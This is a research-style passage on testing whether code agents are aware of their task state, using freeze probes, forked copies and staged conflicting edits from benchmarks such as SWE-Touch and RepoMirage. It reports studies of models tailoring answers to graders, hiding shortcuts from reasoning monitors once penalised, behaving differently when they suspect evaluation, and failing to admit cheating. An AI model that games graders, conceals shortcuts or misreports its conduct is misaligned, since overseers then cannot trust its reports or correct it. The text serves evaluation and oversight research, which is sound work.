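**Training on the score** shapes an agent's answers over many runs. If a developer rewards correct probe answers, training strengthens whatever produces them, which may be a better grasp of the task or just knowledge of which answers are usually right. This happens whether or not the agent intends to fit its answers to the probe. Suppose 70% of edits to a project break at least one test. An agent that learns to say "something broke" after every edit will be right 70% of the time without understanding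 any of the edits.

An agent that is **answering for the grader** recognises the question as a test, forms a view of what the grader wants and answers accordingly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and lets its beliefs about the grader's preferences guide its behaviour. This doesn't require a plan to deceive, because the definition covers models that seek approval for its own sake as well as models that seek it to protect some other aim.

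When answers are graded against a snapshot of the task state, the answer that scores best is normally the true one. Freeze probes are therefore less vulnerable to fitted answers than tests of a model's values, where the model can say what the tester hopes to hear. But the agent may still take more care over its answer than over its work. The risk of fitted answers is greater if a judge model does the grading, because it may reward a confident but wrong explanation.

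### What tailoring does to a score

A simple model shows how much tailoring can hide. Let a be the share of questions that the agent can answer from the awareness it already has. Let g be the share of the remaining questions that it answers correctly by other means, such as lookup. Its score is then:

score = a + (1 − a)g

Suppose g is 0.8. An agent with a true awareness of 0.5 scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90, and one with 0.7 scores 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94. The gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 4, because tailoring multiplies every difference in awareness by 1 − g. To detect the difference four times out of five, a tester needs about 93 independent questions per agent when the scores are 0.5 and 0.7, but about 720 when they are 0.90 and 0.94.

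Both agents here are equally good at finding answers by other means. If they aren't, the ranking can reverse. An agent with an awareness of 0.5 and a g of 0.9 scores 0.95, which beats the 0.94 of the more aware agent. A developer who chose by score would pick the agent that knew less about its work before the probe.

Solving the equation for a gives a correction:

a = (score − g) / (1 − g)

This is the correction for guessing with g in place of 1/k. The tester can work out from the number of options how often an agent guessing at random would be right, but has no comparable way to determine g for an agent that can search its own transcript. The result is also very sensitive to the value of g. With a score of 0.90, assuming g is 0.75 gives an awareness of 0.60, while assuming 0.85 gives 0.33.

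In practice, g may be higher than 0.8 when the transcript is available, since Xu and colleagues' fresh reader answered nearly 93% of the questions from the record alone. If g were 0.92, the two agents in the example would be only 1.6 points apart.

Comparing error rates helps a little. The agents get 10% and 6% of the questions wrong, the same ratio as their true gaps in awareness, 50% and 30%. As long as g is the same for both, tailoring shrinks the difference between their scores but doesn't change this ratio. A tester can therefore learn more from the ratio than from the difference in scores, though the ratio will be imprecise with so few errors.

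### Evidence that models answer for graders

The experiments that follow examined how models chose to act, their coding style and their written reasoning. They show that models can tailor their output, but none tested a freeze probe, so they don't show how much a probe would lead models to do so.

Højmark and colleagues, of OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research, tested whether a model follows its grader when the grader and the developer want different things. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be a weak test, because the model might see through it. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward that choice. The researchers therefore used training to change the model's beliefs. They generated fictional documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader rewards one behaviour and another authority prefers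 the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy then favours the behaviour that the grader rewards in its training documents, beliefs about the grader are driving the difference.

The design needs an opposing authority because, if the documents said only that the grader likes a certain coding style, a model that cares about users might infer that users like it too and adopt it for their sake. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known authority (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority each time.

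They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3, now an old model, saved at different points in a training run that rewarded capability and included no safety training. In one coding task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty and breaking it to finish the work. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
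|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts, so chance can't explain the growth in the difference. In a separate experiment, training the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points. The trend in o3 matters most for freeze probes, because it appeared in training that had nothing to do with probes. A model may already tend to fit its answers to the grader before its first freeze. However, the promise created a conflict between satisfying the grader and being honest, which a well-built factual probe doesn't do.

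*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not feed into any production model. Terms associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

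Someone who had read only the wording would have thought the shortcuts were disappearing. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which supports Google's view that the pressure caused the drop. A developer who rewarded or penalised probe answers could create a similar gap between an agent's answers and its work. The risk is smallest for questions such as "Which tests fail?", because the developer can catch a false answer by checking it against a snapshot. It is greater for questions such as "Have you taken any shortcuts?", where a penalty for saying yes would teach the agent to say no.

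### Recognising a test and responding to it

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports AISI's finding that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation in 96% of episodes in one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

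An agent can consider the possibility without believing it or acting on it. The 96% figure also makes the effect hard to measure, because only 4% of runs are left for comparison, and those may be unusual in other ways, such as being very short.

Anthropic's figure is lower, partly because it measures something narrower. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed records of its behaviour, and a judge model scored them. The readouts connected test awareness to a specific choice in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 records, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. But cheema points out that Anthropic did not say how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. Without that information, a tester cannot tell whether the measured behaviour is better or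 worse than usual.

Some evidence comes from OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference to its score, but telling it the correct objective raised the score substantially, and telling it an incorrect one lowered it.

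Test awareness can therefore make an agent look worse as well as better. An agent asked about failing tests during a freeze probe might mistake the question for a check of its caution and answer that it would need to rerun the tests, even though the results are already in its context. Stating the question's purpose plainly would reduce such misunderstandings. It may also make the agent check more carefully than it does in ordinary work, so the tester should use the same wording for every agent.

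A small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, seems to conflict with the OpenAI result. The task was designed to tempt the agent into cheating, and peralice added one line at the top of the prompt saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. This cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The two results may be compatible, because the line announced a test and also hinted that the test was about conduct. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one environment.

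The same post describes a more ordinary mismatch, in which Fable 5.2 claimed that its solutions used certain numbers, but the code contained slightly different ones that changed what the solutions did. In a freeze probe, an evaluator could ask for the value and compare the answer with the file, regardless of what the agent thought the question was for.

Questions about an agent's own conduct are harder to check. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, researchers asked models that had tried to cheat in hacking exercises whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models did not consistently acknowledge it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some described the action but said it was allowed, and may have misunderstood the rules. A probe should therefore separate "Did you search the web for the solution?" from "Did you cheat?". An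 evaluator can check the first answer against the record, but the second also depends on how the agent read its instructions.

If an agent withholds facts, the simple score model needs another term. Let h be the share of the facts it knows but misreports:

score = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)g

An agent that knows 70% of the answers, misreports a fifth of those and gets nothing right by other means scores 0.56, so the tester would underestimate its awareness. The tester cannot tell from the score alone whether h or g is distorting it, and the two can cancel out.

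### What each defence closes

Four defences come up repeatedly, and each leaves at least one route open:

| Defence | Preparation | Lookup | Training on the score | Answering for the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random timing and questions | Mostly closed | Open | Open | Open |
| Questioning a fork | Closed if the agent has no warning | Open | Open | Open |
| Keeping probe scores out of training | Open | Open | Closed, except through selection | Open |
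| Hidden-state classifiers | Open | Partly detectable | Partly detectable | Partly detectable |

**Random timing and questions** discourage narrow preparation. An agent that doesn't know whether the next question will be about tests, files or running processes can prepare only by keeping track of all of them. That is close to what the tester wants, although an agent that does this because of the freezes may behave differently when there are no freezes. Randomness also doesn't stop an agent from looking up the answer once it knows the question.

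Drawing questions at random doesn't protect against training either. Suppose a query bank has 200 questions and each freeze draws ten. Each question has a 5% chance of appearing at one freeze and a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 60 freezes. Training can involve thousands of runs, so the agent would soon see every question. Writing new questions for each evaluation would help more than shuffling old ones, but the agent could still learn the general type of question.

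Forks protect better against an agent preparing for the probe, as long as neither its instructions nor its earlier training has led it to expect freezes. But the forked copy can still look things up in its transcript, and turning off its thinking mode only limits what else it can work out.

That limit is weakening. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The previous best among the models AISI had tested was about six minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty and concern mathematics, not code. Still, a model that can do this much without written working could probably read a question and work out which test an edit broke before writing the first word of its answer.

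Forking also doesn't stop the agent from noticing that it is being questioned. A copy that has spent 14 steps repairing a date parser and is suddenly asked for a list of failing tests may well suspect an evaluation. Making the probe resemble a normal request for a progress report could reduce the suspicion, but this would be hard to verify. Alternatively, the tester could measure the effect by telling half the copies that the scorer values completeness and the other half that it values caution, then asking both the same question about the same snapshot. Because the facts are identical, a consistent difference in the answers would reveal tailoring. Finding no difference would be less informative, since the copies may have recognised the comparison. Højmark and colleagues' method avoids that problem but requires training two versions of the model.

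**Keeping probe scores out of training** removes the most direct way for a good measure to become a bad one. This defence also has the best experimental support, because Google's comparison run shows what happened without the pressure. The rule has to cover selection as well as rewards. Suppose several versions of an agent all have a true awareness of 0.5, but their values of g range from 0.6 to 0.9. Their scores will range from 0.80 to 0.95. A developer who picks the highest scorer will get the version that is best at lookup, even though nobody trained it on the probe. A developer who needs probe scores to choose a version should keep a separate set of questions for the final evaluation.

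Published query banks create a similar problem if they end up in later models' training data. Keeping a bank secret would not stop agents from fitting their answers to the probe in other ways. The o3 results suggest that a model can learn to follow graders in general from training on ordinary coding tasks, and an agent can search its transcript without special training.

The unchecked summary in *ANTE* is partly protected in this way, because the agent gets no direct reward for making it sound right. The final result can still influence the summary, since training reinforces everything the agent wrote during the run.

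Hidden-state classifiers can help because they don't rely on the agent's answer. To detect lookup, the tester would read the original agent's activations before the copy receives the question. If the classifier finds no sign that the leap-day test fails, but the copy then correctly answers that it does, the copy may have found this out only after being asked. If the sign was already present, the answer is more likely to reflect information the agent already had.

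The evidence for such classifiers is too weak to use them as an answer key, because the ones Silva and colleagues trained may have responded partly to how hard a task looked. A classifier can also miss a fact that the agent has stored in a form the classifier can't detect.

Classifiers may be more useful for detecting test awareness that an agent doesn't mention. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness when neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which is stronger evidence than a correlation that the representation mattered. A tester could use such readouts to mark some probe answers as less trustworthy, but couldn't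 learn from them what the agent would have answered without the awareness. Using the readouts as a training target would make them less useful, for the same reason that training on the probe makes the probe less useful.

### Does a correct answer at least show access to the facts?

Someone might reply that most of this is harmless, because an agent cannot reliably name the three failing tests out of 40 without access to that information, whatever its reasons for answering. There are 9,880 ways to choose three tests from 40, so a blind guess would almost never be right.

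The argument is sound for questions like that. If a copy with its tools off answers correctly, the transcript contained enough evidence and the model could use it. So if the agent later submits code that fails one of the three tests, the developer can rule out missing information and look for a failure to act on the information it had.

Freeze probes don't work for every question. "Did the last edit break anything?" has only two answers, and an agent can do well by learning which is more common. With a popular open-source project, the model may remember the answer from public code, which is another reason to use a copy given only the task description as a baseline. If the agent's tools are on during the probe, being able to get the answer means very little, since nearly any agent can run the tests to find out which ones fail.

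The argument also covers only whether the agent can access the facts, not whether it acts on them. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that a model often acted against what it correctly said when asked directly. How much this matters depends on how the developer will use the score. A supervisor who plans to question the agent before accepting its work cares mainly about whether it will give a true answer, so the tailored score of 0.90 is a reasonable guide. If the agent will work alone all night, nobody will ask the questions that bring the missing facts to its attention. Its true awareness of 0.5 is then closer to what the developer needs to know, but the developer can't learn it from the score.

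## Testing awareness by changing the task and watching the response

A tester can change something relevant during a run and see whether the agent's work changes with it. Because the tester asks no question, the agent has no answer to tailor. Suppose the agent repairing the date parser has read the function that handles two-digit years, and a colleague then edits the function so that it reads "24" as 1924. An agent that keeps track of the code should find the edit, by reopening the file or running a test that covers it, and then correct the function or report the problem. An agent that doesn't will probably submit a parser that reads "24" as 1924 instead of 2024.

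### Staged events in the cockpit

Human factors researchers associate the term "implicit performance" with a 1991 article by Nadine Sarter and David Woods, but the method is older. *Measures of Situation Awareness* (Fracker, 1991) describes a 1983 study of fighter pilots in simulated air combat. The researchers recorded whether an enemy was within range of the pilot's weapon and whether the pilot fired. Firing at an enemy in range counted as a hit, and holding fire counted as a miss. Like SACRI, the study also counted false alarms, in this case firing with no enemy in range, because a pilot who fires all the time has no misses.

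Fracker sees the measure's main advantage as capturing what pilots know in the moment, whereas a question may prompt them to work out something they had not been aware of. The drawback is that a pilot can be aware of an enemy and still decide or shoot badly. In Fracker's experiments, the implicit measure was also no more consistent than the better of two kinds of question. Scores from consecutive days correlated at 0.42, compared with 0.49 for questions about whether an aircraft was friendly and 0.13 for questions about its location.

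The errors that Durso and colleagues planted for their controllers work similarly. Pritchett, Hansman and Johnson, writing in Garland and Endsley, call this general method "testable responses". The experimenter stages a situation in which anyone who is aware of it has to act. In one simulator study, airline crews could overhear radio messages suggesting that another aircraft was still on the runway where they were about to land. The expected response was to abandon the landing, but pilots often just queried the controller or each other. When the controller failed to turn them towards the runway in another situation, their behaviour indicated that they had noticed, but they did not react strongly because they were reluctant to assume that the controller had made a mistake. If the experimenters had recorded only whether crews took the expected action, they would have counted these crews as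 unaware.

### Conflicting edits from a simulated user

*SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) brings this kind of test to code agents. It reports that users changed the code in 59% of a collection of real coding sessions. Its benchmark simulates a user who makes a mistaken change. A separate agent writes a small, plausible edit, seven lines long on average, that conflicts with the task. When the tested agent reads or changes the relevant code, the benchmark applies the edit and the simulated user announces it, up to three times per run. The simulated user grows more insistent and, in the last message, tells the agent to stop reverting the edit.

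The 200 tasks come from SWE-bench Verified. For 150 of them, the researchers confirmed that the developers' accepted fix fails when combined with the edit, so an agent can't rely on adding the right fix and leaving the edit in place. For another 42, the accepted fix no longer fitted the edited code, and for the remaining eight, the user sent only messages.

Nine models attempted every task three times with the edits and three times without them. The edits lowered the share of tasks solved by 7.7 percentage points on average. GPT 5.5 fell the least, by 1.3 points to 79.2%, and Qwen3-Coder-480B fell the most, by 16.5 points to 40.7%. Some of the change is due to chance. A task was counted as solved if a model succeeded in most of its runs. By that measure, 215 model-task pairs went from solved to unsolved with the edits, but 71 went from unsolved to solved. For GPT 5.5 the numbers were eight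 and seven, so the edits had no clear effect on it.

A control experiment suggests that the conflict caused the losses, not the interruption. When the user made a small helpful edit instead, the scores of seven of the models fell by 0.1 points on average, compared with 7.2 points for the same seven after conflicting edits. The comparison is not quite fair, because the user made the helpful edit only once. However, in a separate experiment, MiniMax M2.7's score fell by 12 points after a single conflicting edit.

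Tan and colleagues scored the runs only by each task's hidden tests. An agent that overwrote the edit by accident could pass, while one that noticed the edit, objected and wrote a faulty replacement would fail. The 7.7-point drop in success therefore doesn't measure how often agents missed the edit.

The announcements create another problem, because an agent may keep an edit it knows to be wrong if the user insists on it. A smaller experiment separated the edits from the messages. The table shows the change in the share of tasks solved, in percentage points:

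| Model | Messages only | Silent edits | Edits with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | +2.5 | −4.0 | −1.5 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.0 | −9.5 | −12.0 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +3.0 | −2.5 | −3.0 |

The silent edits are the better test of whether an agent notices changes. Each figure comes from one run of 200 tasks, so one percentage point is only two tasks. MiniMax M2.7 is the only model with a clear loss. Most of that loss occurred without any messages, so pressure from the user can't be its main cause.

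The researchers also had GPT 5.5 classify 526 failed runs of tasks that the same model had solved without the edits. In 63.3% of them, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end. In 13.9%, the agent had replaced it with other incorrect code. These labels don't show why an agent kept an edit. It may have never seen the edit, misunderstood it or accepted it.

One Django task shows how hard it can be to tell why an agent failed to act on an edit. A function that renames a record saved the new name to the default database instead of the one specified. The user's edit made the function return early for any database except the default, so the rename would never happen there. GLM 5.1 correctly added the missing database name to the save command, then printed the file, which by then contained the edit. The user also mentioned a "safeguard" that skipped other databases. The agent replied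 that the change had been made, started testing and failed the task. The edit was in its context, but it may have overlooked the edit, failed to see that it blocked the fix, or decided to respect it. Qwen3-Coder-480B wrote that the function already contained a condition that returned early, and it failed too.

### A repository that misleads from the start

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RepoMirage*, also altered the code, but before the run began and without changing what the programs do. They made three kinds of change to tasks from SWE-bench Verified:

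- They routed imports through a chain of four intermediate files.
- They renamed the file that needed repair and placed similar-looking decoys nearby.
- They moved constants out of the code into separate data files.

Across eight models, the average share of tasks solved fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, while the number of files opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. Some of the extra reading was unavoidable because the changes spread the same information over more files.

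The agent has no earlier picture of the repository that could become out of date, so this tests comprehension, not whether the agent notices change. It shows that agents often depend on convenient clues, such as a file name that matches the bug report. But a developer whose repositories have no decoys should not expect a loss of 17 points.

The researchers also turned the alterations into direct tasks, such as restoring a missing link in an import chain or identifying the file that runs. The agents completed only 25.3% of a new set that combined these tasks with repairs spanning several files. MiniMax M2.7 solved the most repair tasks in the altered repositories (65.4%) but had the second-lowest score on the new set (14.8%). This suggests that an agent can often repair a program without being able to reconstruct the structure around it, although the two sets require different work, so their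 scores are not a direct comparison of knowledge and action.

When Li and colleagues told GPT-5 how they had altered the repository and which relations mattered, its score on the import chains rose from 11% to 82%. They conclude that agents find the relevant files but fail to organise what they read. But the hints also supplied facts that the agent might never have found, so part of the gain could have come from information it had failed to look for.

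### What a response can show

A correct response is weak evidence of awareness if the agent would have responded the same way without it. Uhlarik and Comerford (2002), in *A Review of Situation Awareness Literature Relevant to Pilot Surveillance Functions*, point out that people can perform competently without being aware of the situation, by coincidence or because an automated system does the work. A code agent that reruns every test before submitting will catch the colleague's edit without tracking the file.

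The remedy is to measure what the agent does when nothing has changed. A tester can start 40 copies of the run from the same snapshot and apply the edit in 20 of them. Suppose the agent reopens the file in 18 of the 20 runs with the edit and 17 of the 20 without it. The hit rate is 0.90 and the false-alarm rate is 0.85, which gives an A′ of about 0.60, not far above chance. The agent's habit of reopening the file protects the parser, but there is little sign that the edit prompted the agent to look. If the agent reopened the file in only two of the unchanged runs, A′ would be about 0.95.

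The tester should also check that the agent had a fair chance to notice the edit. The agent may have no evidence of it until it reopens the file or a test fails. Whether it should have looked again concerns its working habits more than its understanding.

A staged change also covers very little of the task. Fracker notes that each kind of event needs its own measure, and that some events have no natural response. An agent may know that a server is still running old code, but if its task doesn't involve the server, its actions will never show this. Michael Vidulich, in Garland and Endsley, proposed scoring many small expected actions throughout a simulated flight, such as whether the pilot has selected the right target, and averaging the scores. A tester could similarly check, for every edit, whether the agent runs a test that covers the edited code before it submits. The tester would still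 need to ask questions about facts that call for no action.

### Comparing answers with actions

A tester can combine the two methods. After the agent receives evidence of the colleague's edit, such as a failing test, the tester forks the run and asks the copy which year the parser now returns for "01/02/24". The original agent acts correctly if it restores 2024 or reports the conflict before submitting.

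| | Original acts correctly | Original acts wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **Copy answers correctly** | The agent probably understood the change and used that understanding, unless it acted out of habit | The agent had access to the fact, but the fact did not lead to the right action |
| **Copy answers wrongly** | The agent found out later, followed a useful routine or was lucky | The agent probably missed or misunderstood the change |

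When the agent's answer and action are both correct, runs without the edit show how much of the success is due to habit. When the answer is wrong but the action is right, the question may have come too early. An agent that always runs the full tests before submitting may be safer to leave unsupervised than its answers suggest.

When both are wrong, more questions can help locate the failure. The tester can ask one copy whether the file has changed, a second what the function now does with "24", and a third which tests will fail as a result. These questions roughly correspond to perception, comprehension and projection.

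A correct answer followed by a wrong action bears most directly on whether an agent's stated understanding guides its work. The pattern also appears in pilots. Pritchett and colleagues cite a simulator study of autopilots in which pilots' reactions often differed from what they later said they would do. But there are several other explanations for the mismatch:

- **The question drew attention to the fact.** The copy may have looked up or tailored its answer, while the original never considered the matter.
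- **The agent deferred to someone.** In one *SWE-Touch* run, GPT 5.5 found the user's edit in a list of changes and said it would build on it without reverting anything. It was aware of the edit and respected the user's wishes, but it failed the task.
- **The question was too easy.** In another run, Claude Opus 4.8 dismissed the user's messages as an attempt to manipulate it and wrote the right fix, but left the user's code below it. A form therefore still contained a delete box that it should not have had. The agent's own check found the box and treated it as intended. It could have answered a question about whether the box was there, but not one about whether it should be.
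- **The agent tried and failed.** In a sample of 90 *SWE-Touch* runs, 64 agents acted against the user's edit, and 18 of those still failed.
- **The two copies differed by chance.** The original might have given a different answer, or the copy might have acted correctly.

Repeated runs can narrow these down. Suppose 20 copies of the agent continue from the same step without being questioned, and six correct the parser. The tester asks another 20 copies about the year and lets them continue with their answers in context. If 19 answer correctly and 17 then correct the parser, the agent can use the fact once something draws its attention to it. It may only need a reminder to check for outside changes.

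If 19 copies answer correctly but only six fix the parser, inattention is no longer a good explanation. The tester can then check for deference by telling further copies that they are free to overrule the colleague. Directly instructing others to make "24" mean 2024 would show whether the agent can make the repair, and asking whether the current result meets the requirements would show whether it recognises the conflict. If the agent passes all these checks but still submits 1924 when left to itself, that would be good evidence that what it says about the code does not guide what it does. It could still act on its understanding in other tasks, so the tester would need to repeat the comparison with different kinds of change.
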